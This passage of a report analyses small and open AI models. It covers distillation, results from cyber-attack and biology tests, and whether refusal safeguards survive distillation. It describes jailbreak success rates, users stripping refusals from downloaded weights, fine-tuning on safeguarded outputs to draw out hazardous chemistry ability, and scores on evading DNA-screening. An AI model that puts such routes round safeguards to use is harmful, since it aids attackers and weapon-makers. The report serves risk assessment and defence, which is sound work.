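The best evidence comes from DeepSeek's 32B student, because other versions of the same base model exist for comparison. Alibaba's ordinary chat version, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, scores 47% on GPQA Diamond in Epoch AI's table. The student scores 62%, and R1, its teacher, scored 71.5% in DeepSeek's tests. The student closed about 61% of the gap between the chat version and R1 (15 of 24.5 points). This estimate is rough because the student started from the base model, not the chat version.

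Distillation cut the lag by more than half. Claude 3 Opus had reached 47% in February 2024, so in January 2025 the chat version was nearly 11 months behind the frontier, compared with 4.3 months for the distilled student.

But DeepSeek also trained this base model by reinforcement learning alone, and it reached 55%, gaining all but 7 of the 15 points that distillation had added. Alibaba's reasoning model of the same size, QwQ-32B, reached 59% in March 2025. How much of the improvement to attribute to distillation therefore depends on what the developer would have done without a teacher model.

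About 5 points of the small models' progress on GPQA Diamond also came from better hardware. Epoch AI raised its size limit from 28 to 40 billion parameters when a consumer graphics card with more memory came out. By August 2025, the best model that fitted on the older card scored 68.9%, compared with 74% for the best on the newer one.

It is harder to attribute the progress of small models to changes in architecture. Many recent models are sparse, meaning they use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Qwen 3.5 Flash, for example, uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion. Sparsity makes a model faster, but all the parameters still have to fit in memory, and sparse models tend to do worse than ordinary ones of the same total size.

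Better base models and better teachers usually arrive together, so their effects are hard to separate. DeepSeek's 8B student scored 49% on GPQA Diamond in January 2025, and a new 8B student scored 61% in May. The new student had both an improved R1 as its teacher and a newer Qwen base model, and the scores don't show how much each contributed.

Distillation is also hard to separate from better data, because a base model can learn from AI-written web pages, like those in DeepSeek's pre-training data, before anyone deliberately distils a stronger model into it.

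Some recent progress doesn't depend on long reasoning traces when the model runs. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Qwen3.5 27B at 42 points with reasoning and 37 without. Without reasoning, small models like this one matched the scores of frontier reasoning models from less than a year before. That suggests better base models, but it doesn't rule out distillation, because small models can also be trained on a teacher model's short answers.

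No comparable experiment exists for the open lag. Cloutier and colleagues name distillation as one reason the leading companies' advances don't stay secret for long, but they do not estimate how much it contributes. To measure that, a developer would have to train the same large base model with and without another company's outputs, using equal computation, and then measure the gap between the two versions in months.

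## What tests show in cyber security, biology and chemistry

General tests include few of the tasks a criminal would want done. AISI's cyber study of July 2026 measured open models' lag on attack skills directly. It tested two very large models, GLM-5.2 (753 billion parameters) and DeepSeek V4-Pro (1.7 trillion in one version), so its results are not direct evidence about small models.

### The cyber lag of the large open models

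AISI first gave the models 70 short tasks, each testing a single skill such as finding a flaw in a program, working out what compiled software does, attacking a website or breaking weak encryption. Eighteen of the tasks suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 require one to three years of security experience, 19 require three to ten years, and 8 require more than ten. Each model had five attempts per task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each.

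At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of February. V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier.

AISI also used simulated networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack. The main one, The Last Ones, is a corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

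GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier even when it was new.

AISI estimates that leading open models trail by 4 to 7 months overall, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. This range fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro, which was further behind on the network. The evidence that the lag has shrunk is fairly thin, because the 2025 figure comes from internal tests and the new one rests on two models and a small set of networks. AISI warns that the result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimates them slightly.

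The open models were much cheaper to run:

| Work | Closed model | Open model |
|---|---|---|
| One network run of 100 million tokens | $85 (Opus 4.5 or 4.6) | $46 (GLM-5.2), $1.19 (V4-Pro) |
| One short task that both models always solve | $15.17 (Opus 4.6) | $6.12 (GLM-5.2) |
| One short task that both models always solve | $12.50 (Opus 4.5) | $0.28 (V4-Pro) |

These are the developers' advertised prices, and AISI ran the open models through other providers. For the price of one network run with Opus, an attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times. The extra attempts are an advantage on tasks that V4-Pro sometimes solves, but they help little on a long attack if it gets stuck at the same place every time.

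### An open model finishes the simulation

Kimi K3, an open model far too large for a home computer, has since completed all 32 steps of the attack. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published a joint assessment of the model on 23 July 2026 (NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)). Kimi K3 finished the attack in one run out of ten, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. On average it reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. Four publicly available closed models had also finished the attack, the best in six or seven runs out of ten.

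With one success in ten runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If it is 10%, an attacker who makes ten attempts has a 65% chance of at least one complete success. Repeated attempts are easy in the simulation because it has no defenders who might notice the failures. The two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once somebody directs it to and gives it initial access.

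Open models were much further behind at turning a known flaw into a working attack. ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript and measures how far it gets with each. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, Kimi K3 32.2% and GLM-5.2 24.4%. The highest level is full control, where the attacker can run any code on the target. The American models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws, and the two open models never did. The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the public would not have got the same help from them.

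The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) shows a similar drop in scores as puzzles get harder. The developer Reflection tested its open model Beam, which has 501.3 billion parameters, and 12 other open models on 50 unpublished capture-the-flag puzzles from the security company Irregular. The two best models solved 31 each. Most models solved nearly all of the 14 easy puzzles, but none solved more than six of the 14 hard ones, and only one solved the one puzzle rated expert. The ten puzzles that required a long series of steps mostly remained unsolved. Reflection had not tuned its tools for security work and expects that better ones would raise the scores.

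The best closed models had improved by then. In December 2026, AISI reported results from Zero Energy, a harder simulated network with several defences that real companies use. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra took control of it in every completed run (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although it had done best on The Last Ones in July (The Decoder, *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*). An open model that finished the easier network only once in ten runs would probably have failed too.

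Zero Energy was still easier than a well-run company network. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' main protections, and no security team was watching. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

### Small models know more than they can do

AISI's published comparison of open and closed models includes no small ones. The closest thing to a comparison by size is in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, July 2025), which tested 18 models. It measured security knowledge with several exams, including SecBench, which Cisco also used. It measured practical ability with PACEBench, where a model has to break into simulated systems without human help. Some PACEBench tasks involve a single flaw, while others involve several machines, a chain of attacks or active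 defences. The figures below are percentages.

| Model | Parameters | Security exam (SecBench) | Autonomous attacks (PACEBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7 billion | 86.6 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8 billion | 88.4 | 0.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 32 billion | 88.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 32 billion | 91.6 | 10.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 88.4 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 671 billion | 91.0 | 13.3 |
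| o4-mini | not published | 91.6 | 38.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | not published | 91.1 | 41.7 |

Qwen3 32B ties with o4-mini on the exam but scores about a quarter as much on the attacks, where five of the seven models with up to 32 billion parameters score zero. We can therefore learn almost nothing from an exam score about whether a model can carry out an attack. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since Llama 3.1 405B also scores zero on the attacks.

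The Shanghai laboratory blames much of the failure on difficulty using tools, a skill that DeepSeek's distilled models had little chance to learn. OpenAI's fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b, though much larger, had similar trouble with simulated networks.

Small models had some successes. Qwen3 32B was one of three models that completed the first stages of the chained attack, along with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1. It was also the only model to solve a capture-the-flag puzzle that had taken the first human team 132 minutes. These results predate the small models of 2026, which do far better on general tests and may do better on these tests too.

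### The flaws that Mythos found

A more recent test seemed to show small models matching frontier ones. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave only selected organisations access, citing the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. AISLE, a company with its own AI system for finding flaws, then gave Anthropic's showcase examples to small, cheap open models. AISLE's founder, Fort, reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that these models "recovered much of the same analysis".

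AISLE picked out the relevant code and asked eight models to examine it. All eight recognised a memory error in the operating system FreeBSD, according to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*. *The jagged frontier of AI security* (Tunguz) reports that the error had gone unnoticed for 17 years. It also reports that one of the models has 3.6 billion parameters and costs $0.11 per million tokens to run. The 3.6 billion counts only the parameters used for each token. The model is probably OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which has about 20 billion in total and would still fit on a consumer graphics card.

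Small models had mixed results on a subtler flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD. An online summary, *Small open LLMs replicate Claude Mythos bug hunts*, reports that gpt-oss-120b worked out the whole problem in one run. Qwen3 32B, which had done well on FreeBSD, called the code "robust". A small model's success on one flaw is evidently a poor guide to its success on another.

The main objection is that AISLE had done much of the search itself by selecting the code. Mythos had to search entire programs, while the small models received the faulty function. In an online discussion of the article (2026), one reader quoted AISLE's caveat that it had often added hints about what to look for. A critic in the debate on *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* pointed to an experiment by the security company Semgrep, in which even frontier models missed the flaws when they searched without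 hints. The critic added that AISLE's follow-up found only the simpler FreeBSD flaw.

False alarms make searching a program for flaws much harder than recognising a flaw in a given piece of code. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* noted that AISLE's models caught the flaw in 18 out of 18 cases but also reported a flaw in 12 out of 18 cases where there was none. If ten of a program's 10,000 functions were faulty, a model with these error rates would flag all ten, along with about 6,700 sound ones.

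Larger models also raise many false alarms, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in the tests of the 7B flaw-finding model. In a separate AISLE test of 25 models, small open models raised fewer false alarms than most frontier models, according to Tunguz.

AISLE responds that its own system selects the code. Software can divide a program into pieces, add hints and check the answers, so the model only has to judge one piece at a time. Fort later claimed in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that this approach had found more than 200 publicly recorded flaws. The count is the company's own and covers "widely available or open-source-derived models", which may include large closed ones. The 7B flaw-finding model is better evidence of what small models can do, because it searched whole projects.

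Finding flaws is also only part of what Mythos could do. Anthropic's researchers were most concerned that it could turn flaws into attack components and then combine them into complete attacks (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*). AISLE's recognition test doesn't measure this ability, but on ExploitBench, which does, even Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target.

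Outside evidence also suggests that Mythos was a real advance. AISI reported a significant improvement on multi-step attacks in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, Epoch AI found that newly recorded serious flaws at 21 organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Some of that rise may come from other models or from more people looking for flaws.

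AISLE's test supports the claim that a small model can recognise some serious flaws when a person or program points it to the right code, which is narrower than what its title suggests. This ability helps both attackers and defenders, but defenders have an advantage because they know their own code and can repair the flaws they find.

### What the multiple-choice proxies measure

In biology and chemistry, most published evidence comes from exams. A widely used one, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), is meant to estimate how much hazardous knowledge a model has without publishing that knowledge. Its questions cover background and neighbouring topics, and the most sensitive material was removed. It has 1,273 biology questions and 408 chemistry questions, each with four possible answers, so guessing scores 25% on average.

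A high WMDP score shows that a model knows things a weapon-maker would need to know, but not that it can combine this knowledge into a plan, adapt it to the equipment at hand or work out why an experiment failed.

The Shanghai laboratory used WMDP alongside two tests that are closer to practical work. In ProtocolQA, the model is given a laboratory protocol and a problem, and must choose the best remedy from a list. In BioLP-Bench, the model has to find a deliberate mistake that would make the protocol fail. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

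| Model | Parameters | WMDP biology | WMDP chemistry | Choosing a remedy (ProtocolQA) | Finding the mistake (BioLP-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | – | 60.5 | 43.3 | 79.0 | 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7 billion | 73.5 | 53.7 | 19.4 | 8.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8 billion | 78.6 | 61.8 | 52.8 | 12.2 |
| QwQ-32B | 32 billion | 82.2 | 69.6 | 57.4 | 21.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 32 billion | 83.4 | 67.2 | 63.0 | 18.9 |
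| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 671 billion | 86.3 | 78.9 | 76.9 | 20.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | not published | 87.1 | 75.3 | 73.2 | 30.3 |
| o4-mini | not published | 87.7 | 71.8 | 64.8 | 45.1 |

Every model in the study beat the experts on both parts of WMDP, including Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary model from 2024. Models that score this well have run on home computers for years, so the exam probably no longer separates dangerous models from harmless ones. The expert baseline is also weak, since it comes from only two people working without reference material.

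Small models do much worse when they have to find a mistake. After correcting for guessing, Qwen3 8B scores 85% as high as o4-mini on WMDP biology, but it finds only 27% as many protocol mistakes. Similarly, in AISLE's test, recognising an answer was easier than finding it. QwQ-32B finds slightly more mistakes than R1, which is 20 times its size, so in 2025 the practical gap was mainly between open and closed models.

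Qwen3 8B also gives some idea of what distilled reasoning contributes, because Alibaba trained it partly by distillation and users can switch its reasoning off. Reasoning raised its ProtocolQA score from 29.6% to 52.8%, but added only 1.6 points on WMDP biology and 3.1 points on BioLP-Bench. Step-by-step work helps much more when the question supplies the protocol and the possible remedies than when the model has to know what a working protocol looks like.

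The Shanghai laboratory could not rule out that most of the models had crossed its early-warning line in biology and chemistry. But its scoring for hazardous knowledge combines ability with refusals, so a model can cross the line just by refusing less often. The ability scores are more informative for open models, because users can remove the refusals.

Training can also reduce small models' weakness in chemistry. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) reports that training a 70-billion-parameter open model on a frontier model's harmless-looking outputs closed about 40% of the gap between the open model and an unrestricted frontier model in hazardous chemistry.

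### Beam and the open models of 2026

Reflection's November 2026 comparison used newer and harder biology exams from SecureBio, the non-profit that had also tested gpt-oss. Three of these exams give the model four to ten statements per question, and it must select all the correct ones and no others. With four statements, there are 16 possible selections, so random guessing scores about 6% at best, compared with 25% on WMDP.

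| Exam | Questions | Experts | Beam | Best of the 13 open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 200 | 33 | 48.5 | 59.3 (Kimi K3) |
| Advanced biology, free answers | 96 | 14 | 37.9 | 47.9 (Kimi K3) |
| Practical virology, text only | 107 | 21.1 | 52.0 | 56.4 (GLM-5.2) |
| Laboratory work with human pathogens | 100 | 31 | 61.0 | 61.0 (Beam) |
| WMDP chemistry | 408 | 43.3 | 62.4 | 78.2 (GLM-5.3) |

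All 13 models beat the expert reference score on the pathogen exam. Beam came first, but the next four models were within a point of it. A 100-question exam has a margin of error of nearly ten points, so the ranking means little. More importantly, several open models now answer practical questions about dangerous pathogens better than a typical expert biologist.

The smallest model of known size in this comparison is gpt-oss-120b, which has about 120 billion parameters and is too large to fit on a consumer graphics card. So the results don't show whether small models have reached the same level.

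Beam scores 62.4% on WMDP chemistry, while QwQ-32B, with about a sixteenth as many parameters, scored 69.6% in the 2025 Shanghai study. Reflection didn't let the models reason and took whichever of the letters A to D each model gave the highest probability, whereas the Shanghai laboratory let reasoning models think before answering. The testing method can therefore change how knowledgeable a model appears on the same exam.

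Reflection also tested the models as agents with software tools. On a DNA design task, 11 of the 13 models solved all ten cases at least once in three attempts. On a task about getting past the safety screening used by DNA suppliers, Beam's average score was 28%, but its best of three attempts averaged 52%. A user can benefit from the best attempt only if they can tell which one it is. No one made any DNA, so the scores don't show whether the designs would work.

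Reflection rates Beam's risk as "Limited" in biology, chemistry and cyber security, meaning that it adds no material risk beyond that of comparable open models. The scores fit that rating, since at least one existing open model equalled or beat Beam on nearly every test. But Reflection is judging its own product. The rating is also relative, so the level that counts as normal rises with each release, a weakness that Wallace and colleagues pointed out in OpenAI's approach.

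### From good answers to laboratory work

Reflection also ran a small trial with 20 people who had no scientific education. They had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a historical pandemic virus, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3. An expert marked the plans against 14 weighted criteria. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but 17 of the 20 participants scored zero, and one Kimi K3 user's score of 56 made up about 85% of that group's total.

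Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The trial can't support that conclusion, because it had no baseline group using only the internet. Beam's lower score may also reflect its refusals, which users can remove. On a separate test, Beam declined 65% of high-risk biology requests, while Kimi K3 declined no more than 36%.

A larger study by Amazon did include a baseline. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked non-experts to plan chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Some had a model from the start, some had only a search engine, and some began with the search engine and revised their plans with a model the next day. Experts then rated the plans without knowing which group had written them. The instructions in the model-assisted plans sometimes matched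 expert quality, but the researchers confirmed a material improvement only for radiological attacks.

Gupta and colleagues tested a model before its release and don't claim that their results apply to the released version. They also cite an earlier trial by the research organisation RAND, in which 15 teams planned biological attacks. Teams with a language model did not produce significantly better plans than teams with only the internet (p = 0.64). Those models were from summer 2023, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

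AISI found that frontier models greatly improved non-experts' chances of writing a feasible virology protocol, but writing a protocol doesn't test whether someone can carry it out. Hong and colleagues tested whether models also help with laboratory work in a randomised trial published in February 2026. In the trial, 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks with help from either mid-2025 models or the internet alone. Of the novices with models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet only.

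These percentages are about four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 9 points in favour of the internet to 6 points in favour of the models, and a 6-point gain would nearly double the completion rate. The result is strong evidence against a dramatic effect, such as models enabling half the novices to complete the sequence.

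The simplest explanation for the contrast with AISI's result is that these novices lacked manual skill and the judgement to notice when something had gone wrong, which a text conversation may not supply. They may also not have known what to ask, in which case better models or a little training might help more.

The small models of mid-2025 would probably not have done better, since they were much worse than the best closed models at finding mistakes in protocols. The trial is less reassuring about newer small models such as Gemma 4 31B, which runs on a single graphics card and roughly matches a low setting of GPT-5 from August 2025 on general tests. How much such a model would help a novice in the lab is still unknown.

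## Whether safeguards and withheld knowledge survive distillation

How much a small model would help a novice also depends on whether it answers dangerous requests. A developer can train a model to refuse them, or can keep the dangerous knowledge out of the model. Refusal training tends not to survive distillation, but under some conditions distillation can help keep knowledge out.

### Why students refuse less

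DeepSeek kept reasoning traces that ended in the right answer. A trace that solves a geometry problem shows the student model how to check its work, but not when to decline a request. DeepSeek doesn't list safety among the subjects of its non-reasoning examples either, though the examples it reused from its earlier model, V3, may include some refusals.

The order of R1's training probably made this worse. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company trained R1 for harmlessness in the last stage of reinforcement learning, using a scoring model trained on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. The students learned from a version of R1 from before this stage, and they had no reinforcement learning of their own.

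Five of the six students also started from base models, which developers have not yet trained to act as assistants, so they had few refusals to lose. The 70B student started from Llama 3.3 70B, a chat model that Meta had already trained to refuse some requests. Comparing the 70B student with Llama 3.3 70B is therefore the best way to see whether distillation weakens existing refusals.

There is good reason to expect distillation to weaken the student model's safeguards, since fine-tuning can damage abilities that the training examples don't exercise. If the examples include no refusals, training doesn't penalize a change that improves the student's algebra but also makes it less likely to refuse harmful requests.

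### R1's students and their starting models

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran this comparison in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* and added OpenAI's closed model o3-mini. The table shows the percentage of safe responses.

| Test | Llama 3.3 70B | R1's 70B student | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that break laws or company policies | 52.9 | 46.0 | 70.1 |
| Requests for help with cyber attacks | 27.1 | 22.3 | 80.9 |
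| Requests to misuse a tool that runs code | 70.4 | 43.2 | 95.4 |
| Phishing conversations | 4.0 | 0.0 | 95.0 |
| Malicious instructions inserted into the input | 74.9 | 61.0 | 84.5 |
| Jailbreak prompts | 17.9 | 25.4 | 43.4 |

The student was less safe than Llama on five of the six tests, with the largest drop (27 points) on misuse of the code tool. It did better than Llama on the sixth, jailbreaks, so the paper's claim that distillation reduced safety in every test is too strong. Zhou and colleagues saw reasoning models sometimes identify a danger while working through a request, which may explain the exception. The student also refused slightly more harmless questions than Llama (5.2% against 3.2%, or five more out of 250), so distillation had not simply made it more compliant.

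Llama's scores were low even before distillation. It gave a safe response to only about a quarter of the cyber attack requests, so a large part of the gap to o3-mini did not come from distillation.

When both Llama and the student gave unsafe answers, two automatic scoring models rated the student's as more useful. Part of that difference may only reflect automatic judges' tendency to score long answers higher. In the phishing conversations, the student's social skills scored 1.96 out of 5, compared with 1.61 for Llama. Distillation therefore made the model somewhat more capable of harm as well as less likely to refuse.

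*SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested all six student models on 310 plainly harmful requests and 250 jailbreak prompts. A model judged the responses. In a trial, its verdicts had matched those of human judges 88% of the time.

| Model | Safe responses to plain requests (%) | Safe responses to jailbreaks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B student | 19.2 | 48.8 |
| 7B student | 36.4 | 49.6 |
| 8B student | 46.6 | 48.8 |
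| 14B student | 42.8 | 54.8 |
| 32B student | 50.5 | 57.2 |
| 70B student | 55.3 | 67.2 |
| R1 | 84.7 | 62.8 |
| QwQ-32B (preview version) | 97.1 | 64.0 |

The 32B student keeps 91% of R1's score on AIME but only 60% of its score on plain harmful requests. One would expect this gap if R1 learned most of its refusals after producing the traces.

QwQ, which Alibaba built from a chat model, is the same size as the 32B student and gave safe responses to nearly all the plain requests. A small model that produces long reasoning traces can therefore still refuse reliably. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) likewise found that some reasoning models were well protected and others highly vulnerable.

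Jiang and colleagues scored the reasoning trace as well as the final answer. In 22.4% of the R1 family's responses to plain requests, the trace contained unsafe material but the final answer was safe. A company that hosts the model can hide the trace from users, but someone who runs the model at home can read it.

The students' refusals were also inconsistent. In a smaller test, the 32B student responded five times to each of 60 plain requests. Overall, 58.7% of its responses were safe, but all five were safe for only 31.7% of the requests. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence that the model will refuse the same request again.

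### What it costs to restore refusals

Jiang and colleagues then tried to make the 7B and 8B students safer by training them on 40,000 more examples, a mix of harmful and harmless requests. One version of this data paired the requests with safe answers from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model that does not write reasoning traces. The other paired them with traces and answers from R1's 70B student, and included a request only if all five responses sampled for it were safe. All figures in the table are percentages.

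| Model | Safe on plain requests | Safe on jailbreaks | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B student | 36.4 | 49.6 | 83.4 | 39.3 |
| 7B with GPT-3.5 answers | 95.2 | 96.8 | 79.4 | 14.5 |
| 7B with safe traces | 53.4 | 61.2 | 83.6 | 39.6 |
| 8B student | 46.6 | 48.8 | 86.6 | 40.4 |
| 8B with GPT-3.5 answers | 98.1 | 97.2 | 70.0 | 17.4 |
| 8B with safe traces | 62.3 | 62.8 | 83.2 | 40.5 |

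The GPT-3.5 answers made both students safe on nearly every request but cut their programming scores by more than half. The safe traces preserved the programming score, but the 7B student still gave unsafe responses to almost half of the plain requests. The gains on jailbreaks may be overstated in both cases, because the training requests and the test prompts came from the same collection.

A likely reason for the loss in programming is that the GPT-3.5 examples taught the students to answer without working through the problem first. Similarly, when Jiang and colleagues made the original students skip the trace, at least 95% of their responses to plain requests were safe at every size from 1.5B to 70B. The students could evidently refuse, but usually didn't once they started reasoning about how to answer. But skipping the trace also gives up the reasoning that distillation was meant to provide.

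Later studies looked for ways to restore safety with fewer side effects. *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports that training on safety examples from a different model family raised the safety of one R1 student by 25.3% but lowered reasoning scores in every pairing of models. It instead has the student write its own safe responses, prompted by an added instruction to refuse, and then trains the student on them, which left its reasoning intact. *SafeSteer* (2026) uses on-policy distillation, in which a teacher grades the student's own text. The teacher refused almost all of 805 harmless instructions, but the student did not learn to do the same.

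Copying a teacher's refusals can also make a small model less safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), small models became easier to jailbreak after training on a teacher's responses to harmful prompts. When the researchers kept only simple refusals, jailbreaks succeeded less often against two 8-billion-parameter models, but still about 7 points more often against a 2-billion-parameter model. Scores on school mathematics fell with either set of examples.

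Restored refusals can also be narrow. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two safety-tuned versions of the 7B model distilled from R1. Both responded safely every time the harmful aim was stated outright, but were less reliable when they had to infer it from fragments in a long text.

In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), student models learned from teachers that reason about safety before answering. The students still answered some requests unsafely, but for many of those requests, more than half of eight attempts were safe. The paper attributes the unsafe behaviour to the base model. If so, fine-tuning on good examples masked the old behaviour without replacing it.

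### Filters stay on the provider's servers

DeepSeek's public R1 service has another safeguard outside the model. After each exchange, software checks the user's message against a list of risky keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation to V3 with a set of safety rules, and V3's output determines whether the service withdraws the answer.

To measure what this layer contributes, DeepSeek asked 1,120 risky questions in Chinese and English, first directly and then combined with jailbreak prompts. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers.

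| Model | Direct questions | With jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| R1 alone | 25.2 | 85.9 |
| R1 with risk control | 8.5 | 4.3 |
| V3 alone | 17.6 | 36.4 |
| V3 with risk control | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 22.0 | 30.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 26.2 |

With jailbreaks, R1 alone gives unsafe answers 20 times as often as the full service. Someone who downloads R1 gets the model in the "alone" row, because the keyword list and the reviewing model are separate programs on DeepSeek's servers. DeepSeek advises developers who offer R1 as a service to build a similar system, which a business with customers has reason to do. Someone who wants harmful answers has no reason to add one.

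Closed models' scores include the effect of whatever filters their providers use, so they are comparable only to the scores of R1 with risk control. That version looks safer under jailbreaks than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but R1 alone looks far worse.

DeepSeek also reports R1's average score on six public safety tests, which falls only from 95.0 to 85.9 without the risk control. The entire drop comes from HarmBench, where R1's score falls from 89.3 to 35.0. HarmBench is the only one of the six for which DeepSeek gives a second score, without the risk control. That lower score partly reflects copyright violations, because R1 wrote out song lyrics on request, so it exaggerates how often R1 gives dangerous help.

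DeepSeek ran these tests on R1 but not on the students. The students probably depend on outside filters even more than R1 does, because every student gave far fewer safe responses to plain requests than R1 did in tests by Jiang and colleagues.

### Leaving knowledge out of pre-training

Removing a model's refusals does little to help an attacker if the model never learned the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats.

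Their filter first searches the training documents for terms from a list that a language model had compiled from 24,453 biology documents. More than 90% of the training documents contain too few of these terms to need further checking. A small classifier, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, then selects which of the remaining documents to remove. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, or about a day and a half on 80 chips.

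The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded every document that the word list flagged, which removed 8.42% of the pre-training documents. A milder version used the classifier for the last 50 billion tokens of training and removed 4.96% of the documents in that stage, compared with 9.36% under the strictest version. The researchers deliberately erred toward removing too much, because a model can do without a harmless paper on viruses more easily than it can be made to unlearn a dangerous one.

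The filtered models scored low on the biology part of WMDP and showed no loss in unrelated abilities. O'Brien and colleagues then trained them further on text about biological threats to see how quickly the missing knowledge would return. The models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens. Protections added after pre-training usually fail within a few hundred steps, so the filtered models lasted more than ten times as long.

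The result has important limits:

- The models were weak. The unfiltered one reached only about 50% on WMDP biology, compared with 73.5% for Qwen2.5 7B in the Shanghai laboratory's tests. A stronger model might work out more of the missing material from neighbouring science.
- The further training was modest. Cisco used 5 to 8 billion tokens of security text to build its specialist, which is at least 17 times as much, although text about biological threats is much scarcer.
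- Filtered models could still use dangerous information that appeared in their input, for example from a search tool. Another protection, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material, helped with this. But no defence in the study withstood attacks that combined several approaches.

Filtering training data probably works better for biology than for cyber security. Much of the hazardous knowledge in biology consists of specific facts, which a model has to get from its training data. But a model that can program well already has many of the skills needed to find and exploit software flaws, and a developer could not filter out those skills without making the model worse at programming.

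### Distilling from a cleaned teacher

Filtering has to happen before pre-training. Unlearning is an attempt to remove an ability afterwards, usually by training the model to do badly on selected material, but the ability tends to return after a little fine-tuning. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed why this happens and found that distillation can help prevent it.

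The researchers used small models with 100 million parameters and harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. One model learned English and Korean, and another learned only English. They trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's probabilities until the two behaved almost identically. They also trained a network that started with random parameters to match those probabilities. Then they trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps.

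The formerly bilingual model recovered its Korean quickly, while the student that had started blank learned Korean about as slowly as the model that had never been trained on it. A second experiment found the same pattern with multiplication and division as the unwanted skills and addition and subtraction as the wanted ones. Before the retraining, the two students' outputs were indistinguishable, so testing a model's outputs is not enough to show that its knowledge is gone.

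In practice, a developer doesn't have a perfectly clean teacher. Lee and colleagues therefore applied three existing unlearning methods to the full model and distilled each result into a blank network of the same size. All the distilled models relearned the unwanted skill more slowly than the models that had only been through unlearning, and some came close to a model trained on filtered data. The blank student learns only from the teacher's outputs, where the suppressed skill hardly appears. The method worked less well when unlearning had damaged the teacher. One arithmetic teacher kept only 62% accuracy on the wanted skills and 6.8% on the unwanted ones, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the best.

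Training a blank network is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation:

starting parameters = (1 − α) × unlearned model's parameters + α × β × random noise

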